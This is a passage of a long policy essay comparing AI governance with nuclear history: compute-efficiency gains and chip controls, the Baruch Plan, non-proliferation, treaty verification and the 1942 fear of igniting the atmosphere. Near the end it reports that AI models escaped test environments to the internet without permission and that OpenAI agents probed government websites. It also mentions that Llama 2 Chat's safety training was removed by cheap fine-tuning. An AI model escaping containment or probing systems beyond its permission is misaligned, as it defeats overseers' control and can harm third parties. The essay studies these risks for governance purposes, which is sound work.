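All four rates have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. It cites the example of GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

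In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. One of its methods was to look directly at how much less compute later models needed to reach the same ability. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold. The researchers had little data and consider this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the true rate is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

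The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. The analysis combines Epoch's compute estimates with models' test scores, and gets 60-fold from a weighted average and 16-fold from the median. The 60-fold rate can hardly last, because after five years of it a single H100 could do in about seven minutes what had once taken 10²⁶ operations.

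But MIRI is measuring the right thing for this purpose. It estimates the resources later developers need to reach a level that someone else reached first, and these are the developers chip controls are meant to stop. They can read published research and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, so they may well progress faster than the leaders did.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a better method may save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. In its example, the same method might halve the compute needed at 10¹⁵ operations and cut it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. According to one 2025 study, most of the apparent progress has come from a handful of methods like this. If so, small developers will gain less than the table suggests, which would make it easier to control AI through chips. However, Epoch AI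 suspects that most of the progress may come from better data, and chip controls don't stop people from copying data.

### How much time chip controls buy

These rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how long controls would work. Suppose the first developer needs *C* operations to reach some ability, everyone else can afford only *c*, and the need falls *k*-fold a year. The others can reach the same ability after

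*t* = log(*C* ÷ *c*) ÷ log *k* years.

Suppose the leader trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and a small group can afford 10²³, about half a million dollars' worth of rented chips. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold each year, the group catches up after 6.3 years. It catches up after 3.9 years if the yearly fall is sixfold and 3 years if it is tenfold. Export controls that cut the group's compute to a tenth would add about two years at the threefold rate, 15 months at sixfold and a year at tenfold. These figures assume that the group's budget and chip prices stay the same, so the real delays would probably be shorter.

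Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but they can't prevent it forever. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that such controls may affect when people get an ability more than whether they do. A delay of a year or two could be very useful if governments used it to find and fix the weaknesses that a dangerous model would exploit, but it would help little if they treated the controls as permanent, as some Americans treated the ore monopoly.

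Chip controls stay effective longer if the aim is only to keep a rival behind the leader. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the newest systems need more chips than earlier ones did, even as older abilities come to need fewer. Controls could lose this advantage if adding compute stopped producing much improvement.

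Regulators who want to catch models with a given level of ability have to keep lowering their threshold for training compute. Otherwise, *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, developers will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it, on small clusters that nobody monitors or, in the extreme case, on one consumer graphics chip. But each reduction brings in more universities and small companies that do nothing dangerous. Some specialized models are already far below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. The American order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help somebody design a weapon.

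### A finished model can be copied

Controls on fissile material work partly because knowledge alone doesn't produce a bomb. The Soviet Union had the American design but still had to build reactors and factories. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear equivalent to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who gets the weights can skip the training, which is what most of the chips are needed for. A thief can also make as many copies of a stolen model as he likes, which he can't do with a warhead.

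Copying also makes a developer's safety measures easier to defeat. Meta publicly released the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model after testing it for safety. Researchers with one chip and $200 then trained it further until it answered most harmful requests.

Chips still matter after a model has spread, because every copy needs some to run on. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need a few dozen chips, while a service with thousands of users needs thousands of chips. A rival that steals a model but has few chips can't run millions of copies for research or war. This limit is much less useful against a terrorist, who might need only a few good answers about a pathogen.

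The chokepoint for the weights themselves is the company that holds them, which can protect them from thieves and choose not to publish them. But AI Frontiers notes that companies have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available. Makrehchi sees the same pattern in earlier computing technologies, where production stayed concentrated while use spread to almost everyone. A government that restricted chip exports but let companies publish their most dangerous models would be restricting the means of making these models while letting the models themselves spread.

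### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Many critics reject the comparison's assumption that keeping AI from some people would be good if it were possible, because AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is weapons. Most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many military uses will be tasks like planning and maintenance. The essay adds that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If free models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips won't prevent most of the uses that matter.

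Narayanan and Kapoor object on similar grounds in their essay on AI as a normal technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already too widespread for non-proliferation to work, and that confining AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in software.

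Supporters of control can reply that nuclear technology had peaceful uses too. In the 1940s and 1950s, nobody knew that it would supply only a small share of the world's energy. According to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, its prospects looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's do to policymakers today. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 spread nuclear technology for civilian use. Vermeer thinks it probably sped up the spread of weapons, but he also cites a historian who credits it with many of the most important parts of today's control system. Chemistry is an even better example of a widely useful technology with controlled inputs, since it is useful almost everywhere and governments still restrict the particular chemicals that go into chemical weapons.

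Supporters also reply that only the most capable AI systems need controlling. A small company that uses AI to sort its invoices would never come near a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The first reply is right that a technology can have thousands of uses and still contain a dangerous part that governments control. But a physical measurement separates uranium for ordinary reactor fuel from uranium for weapons, and no such measurement exists for AI. The same model may help one chemist find a drug and another find a poison, and nobody can tell by inspecting its weights which of them will use it. Controlling only the most capable systems is sensible, but it requires a way to identify them. The number of operations used in training is a convenient substitute for testing directly what a model can do, but it becomes less accurate every year.

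Most countries also give up very little by doing without weapon material, while doing without advanced AI could slow their medical research and weaken their economies. Buyers therefore have more reason to evade controls on AI, and sellers have more reason to lobby against them. Hatz also reports the complaint, which critics make about the nuclear system too, that control by a club of advanced countries deepens the division between them and everyone else.

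AI's value increases gradually rather than at a threshold, which both weakens and strengthens the case for controls. A rival with somewhat worse chips still gets much of the benefit, but keeping it two years behind preserves an advantage. A two-year delay matters less for nuclear weapons, because a country that gets the bomb late still has a nuclear weapon. Some dangers of AI do have a threshold, however. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after better models are built.

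The objection that AI is general-purpose is therefore very strong against a plan to keep advanced AI from most of the world, but much weaker against a plan to delay a few especially dangerous abilities. AI Frontiers would rely on standards and existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These would suit most uses of AI, but they mainly govern people who want to sell a safe product or fly a safe aircraft. They would do little about someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

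### What other precedents explain better

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The last three, and electricity, are each a better analogy than the bomb for some questions about AI.

| Question about AI | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Can a government stop software from spreading? | Encryption | Controls slowed it, but determined users got it anyway |
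| Will researchers hold back voluntarily? | Genetic engineering | They did in the 1970s, but one scientist did not in 2018 |
| What happens if private bodies set the rules? | The internet | It grew quickly, and governments lost some influence |
| How will AI change the economy? | Electricity | The effects took decades |

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the closest precedent for a model whose weights are public. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government concern. Then academics invented a form suited to ordinary commerce, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to stop it from spreading. The government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. By about 2000, under pressure from business and the courts, the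 government had dropped most of these rules.

The controls probably did limit the spread of strong encryption. But Vermeer concludes that motivated users, who may have been the ones the government worried about most, could still get it. American software companies lost sales, and engineers built deliberately weak encryption into technical standards so that products could be exported. The weak versions caused security problems for decades, and in 2023 researchers found flaws linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use. A government that required companies to weaken their public AI models might similarly hurt honest users more than criminals.

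Encryption is a limited precedent because it ran on ordinary computers and could be developed without thousands of special chips. We can therefore learn little from its history about whether governments can control the training of the largest models. The stakes were also lower, since the NSA feared losing access to messages, which was serious but not a catastrophe on the scale that some people fear from AI.

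Genetic engineering is a better guide to voluntary restraint. In the early 1970s, scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that they might accidentally create something dangerous, such as a cancer-causing microbe. They called for a pause in certain experiments, which academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. In 1939, by contrast, physicists failed to persuade their French colleagues to keep quiet about fission.

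Vermeer attributes this success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow question about safety. Conditions had changed by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited, in breach of his country's regulations. Other researchers had known what he was doing and hadn't stopped him. A court later sent him to prison for three years. AI looks more like genetics in 2018 than in 1975, because it involves large commercial interests and people disagree about its risks.

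Even the success of the 1975 Asilomar conference was incomplete. Vermeer treats genetic engineering as having no military use, but only by leaving out biological weapons. The Soviet Union was building up its vast secret biological weapons programme in the same decade that its scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar. Voluntary rules worked for scientists who published their results but didn't restrain a government working in secret, which is the case that matters most in a rivalry between states.

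The internet is a useful comparison for who sets technical rules. The American government paid for much of the early research, then in 1995 handed its main network over to private companies. Engineers set the standards through open discussion, and their standards body once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. The government kept some influence by regulating the physical equipment, as advocates of chip controls hope to do with AI. But the internet's founders did not think they were building something dangerous. Vermeer notes that people who want AI to develop as openly as the internet must still explain how openness would deal with the most serious risks.

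Electricity is the best precedent for how AI might spread through the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines to suit the motors. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also covers how armed forces adopted electricity, which may be a better guide to most military uses of AI than a single decisive weapon. But electricity is no precedent for a technology that helps to improve itself or one whose finished product anyone can copy. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how little the labour market will have changed by 2035, but disagrees with them about whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

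*Analysis of key AI analogies* argues that no precedent could match AI on all of the fifty or more characteristics that matter for governing it. Vermeer deals with this by matching different kinds of AI systems to different precedents. Controls like those on nuclear technology might suit dangerous systems that need great resources and physical equipment. He suggests looking to genetic engineering for dangerous systems that many people can build, and to the internet for systems that pose little risk.

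This is sensible, but an ability can move from one group to another over time. When only a few companies can afford to train a model with some dangerous ability, limits on chips can work roughly as limits on fissile material do. A few years later, the ability may be cheap enough for thousands of organizations, or somebody may have published a model that has it. In either case, the history of encryption becomes the better comparison. A government that controls chips should use the time before then to prepare for when the controls no longer work.

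## International control after 1945 and agreements on AI

One way to prepare for controls on inputs to stop working is to reach an agreement with rivals first. The United States tried this in 1946, when it offered to place atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer took shape and why it failed.

### What the plans required

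The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control before the bomb was built. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt predicting an arms race after the war. He wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union, while it was still an ally, about their project and then to negotiate. States would have given up their atomic secrets in return for some "guarantee of common security", but Bohr didn't say how inspections would work or what would happen to existing plants. He met Roosevelt that August and believed he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

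By March 1946 an American committee had worked out a detailed plan for international control. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company, sponsored the work, and Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of the report. He and his colleagues considered inspections a weak safeguard. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly supplying a bomb programme. Banning national plants would make any such plant a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could lead to a weapon. It would spread these plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the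 report relied on openness and cooperation rather than on immediate punishment.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made the plan tougher. On 14 June he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order of the steps.

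| Plan | What states would give up | Enforcement | When America would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Atomic secrets | Not worked out | Not worked out |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Uranium mines and all plants with a military use | An international owner, and openness | Last, with no date |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Dangerous plants, and the veto on atomic matters | "Swift, and sure punishment" | Last, after a survey of Soviet resources |
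| Gromyko, June 1946 | Atomic weapons | Each country's own courts | Within three months |

The talks broke down mainly over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and factories at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The Americans found Gromyko's three-month deadline just as unacceptable, because they would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

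Baruch fought hardest over the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to block the punishment of a country that broke the treaty. But, as Wallace pointed out, a veto would not stop the other members from responding to a serious violation however they liked, including by going to war.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union would veto the plan in the Security Council. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post, negotiations continued until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

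### Wide support that didn't last

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the American government offered even this much. People expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next big war, the last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already setting up new international bodies, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control.

The support was shallow, however. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. A month later 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council.

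Officials had mixed motives as well. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up the Acheson–Lilienthal committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his department. Some hard-headed supporters expected the talks to fail and wanted Moscow to get the blame. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, became a strong advocate only as he was about to retire, when doing so carried little risk for him. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and public support dropped. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

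Secrecy made the government's thinking worse. Few people could challenge General Groves's belief that a Soviet bomb was many years away, because he based it on secret uranium purchases that he wouldn't discuss. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but the project's rules on who could discuss what kept them from making their case. Officials who believed Groves saw little reason to bargain away a monopoly they expected to outlast their careers.

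Secrecy also applied within the US military. In January 1946, planners who had not been told the size of the American stockpile drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, including the reserve. The United States had fewer than ten bombs at the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe concede that secrecy can also help diplomacy, as it did when President Nixon approached China without first facing an angry public. The harm in 1946 came from letting one man control the evidence that everyone else needed to make their decisions. A government that learns about foreign AI only from companies that want to race has much the same problem.

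### Would fairer terms have worked?

If Truman had sent Acheson to the United Nations in March 1946 instead of Baruch, whose appointment he soon regretted, that small change would have produced a fairer offer. Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless, so he would probably have presented something close to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The terms would have been fairer still if the United States had also offered to stop making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began.

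Stalin would still very probably have refused. He was committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. His recollection comes late and from an interested party, but it fits what Stalin did. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that only very different circumstances might have saved it, such as two roughly equal arsenals or far less conflict over Europe.

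Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the terms of the American offer. Their RAND study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, is the one in Hatz's review that blames the refusal on Soviet fear of permanent American superiority. If this was the main reason, a better offer might have had a chance. But it is hard to see what a fair offer would have looked like in 1946. Even if the Americans had destroyed their bombs, they would still have known how to build them. If the agreement had later collapsed, they would have had new ones long before the Soviet Union had its first. Stalin could remove that disadvantage only by building a Soviet bomb.

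Even if he had signed, the agreement might not have lasted. Oppenheimer's plan left power stations in national hands because he thought the new authority could "denature" their fuel, treating it so that nobody could use it in a weapon. This turned out to be impossible, so the authority would have had to ask its members a few years later for control over their power stations as well. If an AI treaty relies on a safeguard inside the models and that safeguard later fails, its members may have to renegotiate it too.

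A similar problem of fairness would arise if governments froze AI development today. The leading country would keep its best models, its experienced researchers and most of its chips, and could restart sooner than anyone else. Its rivals could reasonably object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, that the agreement would preserve the leader's advantage. This objection would be much weaker if they were almost level with the leader when the freeze began.

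### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty came later

The superpowers agreed on nuclear controls in the 1960s, once each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues consider that condition essential to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. They included West Germany, which worried Moscow, and China, which worried both superpowers. The two governments formed a tacit partnership and began serious talks in Geneva in 1965.

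The treaty required much less of the superpowers than the plans of 1946 would have. They kept their arsenals, promised in general terms to work towards disarmament, and persuaded other countries to accept inspections. They agreed to direct limits on their own weapons in 1972. That year, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks, so officials were already using it as an analogy.

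Mutual vulnerability is a convincing explanation for Washington and Moscow, but it doesn't cover everyone. France and China, which also had the bomb, joined the treaty only in 1992. Of McNamara's eight countries, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons. Minval points out that the countries that held back often had their own reasons. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.

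Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint. A narrower agreement may come sooner than a general treaty. The United States and China could agree that neither wants terrorists to have an AI that helps them make a pathogen, even if they disagree about everything else. Like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, such an agreement would be aimed at third parties and would do little to slow the two leaders.

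### If nobody had used the bomb in 1945

Hiroshima gave people a reason to support control, and it may also have made them less willing to use the bomb again. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence alone can't explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, when its opponents had none. She thinks a moral norm against using nuclear weapons restrained American leaders, even some who wished it didn't exist.

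The record of the early years supports her. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his permission, and he told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing "all those kids". In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that it was already having an effect.

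Without Hiroshima, the first use of a nuclear weapon might have come in Korea. By the end of 1950, American forces there were losing ground to Chinese troops. A president who had never seen photographs of a city destroyed by an atomic bomb might have treated the bomb as a larger version of an ordinary one, as some of his generals did. This is plausible but far from certain, because Truman also feared a wider war with the Soviet Union and wanted to keep bombs in reserve for it.

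The norm explains much less about the crises between the superpowers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Minval recounts, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. American officers were planning an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. Fear of retaliation made both leaders look for a way to end the crisis, but they also needed luck because neither fully controlled his own forces.

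The public may also be less attached to the norm against nuclear use than Tannenwald's account suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. The respondents were answering a survey, not ordering a strike, but the result suggests that a taboo that depended on public horror would be fragile.

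So the bombings probably helped to prevent later use in limited wars, but deterrence and luck explain more about why the confrontations between Washington and Moscow did not turn nuclear. Without Hiroshima, the first use might have come later, with more and bigger bombs. The Soviet programme might also have been slower, and there might have been a little more trust, as Bohr hoped, but far fewer people would have demanded international control.

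Governments can agree to ban a weapon before it causes a disaster. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had put them into general use. But these lasers were easy to give up because they offered little military advantage, and advanced AI will probably be harder to give up.

### Which stage AI has reached

In recent months OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. The reports alarmed Washington, but Minval's essay argues that AI has not yet had an event comparable to Hiroshima, and that these incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain public pressure for lasting controls.

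Governments and companies have nevertheless done more than this comparison would suggest. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models later that month, after its agents had probed American government websites. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

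On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is more like the promises geneticists made at Asilomar than a treaty.

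The most important step may be the one between the US and Chinese governments. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that on 25 September the US announced regular talks with China and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. Gizmodo reports that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

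The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Encouragingly, the United States and China agreed on their channel without an AI crisis on that scale. But the hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and none of these measures limits what the United States or China may build.

The current state of AI doesn't match any single year of the nuclear era. Public fear of AI is closer to fear of the bomb in early 1945 than in 1946, after newspapers had shown people what it does to a city. The balance between the leading countries looks more like that of the 1960s, because Chinese developers are much closer to American ones than the Soviet Union was to the United States in 1946. This removes one obstacle Baruch faced. But in the 1960s both sides understood how they could destroy each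 other, and nobody has an equally clear idea of what AI would let one country do to another. A proposal that needs strong public pressure is therefore premature, while the conditions for talks between officials about accidents and terrorists may already exist.

### What inspectors would have to see

Any agreement that limits what countries build needs a way to catch cheating. Nuclear arms control experts found ways to do this. A 1987 treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, so the Soviets did not have to open the missiles.

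Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think AI has no equivalent to these measurements. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet prove what a model will do in a way that other experts would accept.

Mauricio Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. According to Hatz, he argues that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This would require inspectors to concentrate on things they can check, above all chips, and governments to develop the methods and institutions in advance. His argument seems right for a limit on very large training runs. But checking chips would not help much to enforce a rule about what a model may do, because the same chips can run both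 harmless and dangerous models.

Time makes inspections harder for AI. Suppose that a country gains *G* by cheating successfully and loses *P* if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is above

*G* ÷ (*G* + *P*).

If *G* is 900 and *P* is 100, inspectors need a 90% chance of finding the violation. If each monthly visit has a 30% chance of finding it, their chance after *n* visits is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 66% after three months and 92% after seven. A secret bomb programme usually takes years, so even mediocre inspections have time to find it, but a large training run may take only a few months. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that inspectors of AI training would need continuous monitoring or much better methods than occasional visits.

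Zaidi and Dafoe describe another obstacle, a trade-off between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans in 1946 would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants. With AI, the location of a large data centre is rarely much of a secret, but its owner has good reason to hide the model and the methods used to train it. An inspector who copied these would do more damage than one who recorded the data centre's location. AI therefore needs something like the neutron measurement, a test that can show how big a training run is without revealing what the developer has learned.

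Some agreements don't need inspectors. The proposed standstill on hydrogen bombs relied on other countries probably being able to detect a test, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may have to begin with measures that build confidence, such as telling each other about military AI research, and leave limits for later. Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarizes, shows that sharing information can also be difficult. Countries could share simple safety measures fairly easily, but sharing complex ones meant revealing sensitive details, which required a good deal of trust.

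### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for an AI inspection body. Its supporters point out that it sets safety standards, does research, checks that countries keep their promises and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. An AI agency could likewise offer countries help in return for inspections. According to Minval, Haydn Belfield, who now works at Google DeepMind, has proposed a version in which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

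Critics doubt that the agency works well enough to copy. Until 1991 its inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb at undeclared facilities, some of them on the same sites. The agency later gained the right to look more widely, but only in countries that agree to it. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI agency that visited only registered data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited. The critics in Hatz's review add that AI changes faster than international bodies can, that private companies build most of it, and that governments don't agree on how dangerous it is.

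The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, writing for the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, disputes another common objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI doesn't. She argues that the nuclear line was never clear either. Most crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where the line lay, and governments settled them through long negotiations. They chose controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Her argument answers the claim that AI has too many uses to regulate, but it doesn't provide a measurement that inspectors could use for AI, like the one that separates reactor fuel from weapons uranium.

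Many of the researchers Hatz reviewed would rather combine several bodies than copy one. Technical standards, accident reports and checks on chips could each have their own organization, as aviation and climate science do. This would be easier to start because countries could join one part without accepting the rest, but a government that wanted to avoid inspections could join only the parts that don't require them.

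The greatest difficulty is political. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima as a much weaker substitute for what Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, and it became effective in the 1970s because Washington and Moscow both supported it. The two leading powers in AI have not shown similar agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, recounts that in July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States had publicly committed itself to winning the AI race. An AI agency would fail if either country saw it as the other's instrument. An adviser to the Soviet delegation raised this objection to atomic control in 1946, predicting that an international authority would in reality probably be American. The dialogue due to resume by November is a better place to begin, because inspectors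 will need the support of both governments before they can do their work.

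## The fear of igniting the atmosphere and the fear of losing control of AI

Treaties and inspections mostly guard against what a government might do with a finished weapon, but a technology can also do harm before anybody decides to use it. Nearly all the danger of the bomb lay in its use. Developing it also killed people, including two Los Alamos physicists who died after laboratory accidents in 1945 and 1946, but such accidents threatened few people outside the laboratory. People who fear losing control of AI worry that a system could do serious damage while its developers are still training or testing it.

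The distinction determines when a safety check must happen. Klyman and Piliero want governments to require risk assessments before a company deploys an advanced system, much as they do for research on dangerous pathogens. That would be too late for a danger that arises in training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Sam Altman has since said that the industry's older safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

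Nuclear history has one famous case of a danger to everyone that would have come from development alone.

### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. He asked whether that heat could make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in which nuclei join and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The same question applied to hydrogen in the oceans.

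Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that Compton treated the question as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory. But Ord points out that an American halt would not have removed the danger, because a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Oppenheimer and Compton decided to continue, for fear of Germany, while they tried to measure the risk.

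The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would go ahead only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter, so one version probably reverses the numbers by mistake. Neither version fits Compton's recollection that no chance was acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That is few compared with the tens of millions the war killed, but it leaves out the later generations who would never have lived, and nobody had asked the people alive at the time whether they accepted the risk.

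Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Bethe had thought so from the start. In 1942 he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and by his own account he quickly convinced Teller, then Oppenheimer when Oppenheimer returned from seeing Compton.

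At Los Alamos, Konopinski went through the problem in detail. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the results in a report dated 1946, the year after the first test. Their argument, which Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, compares two rates. Air that is hot enough for fusion gains energy from the reactions and loses energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger, so the physicists calculated

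safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

The reaction dies out whenever this ratio is above 1. They found that it fell as the air got hotter, but never below about 1.6. No bomb then under consideration could heat the air enough to reach that minimum, and they expected another effect to drain energy even faster if a much larger bomb did.

### How much the calculation could bear

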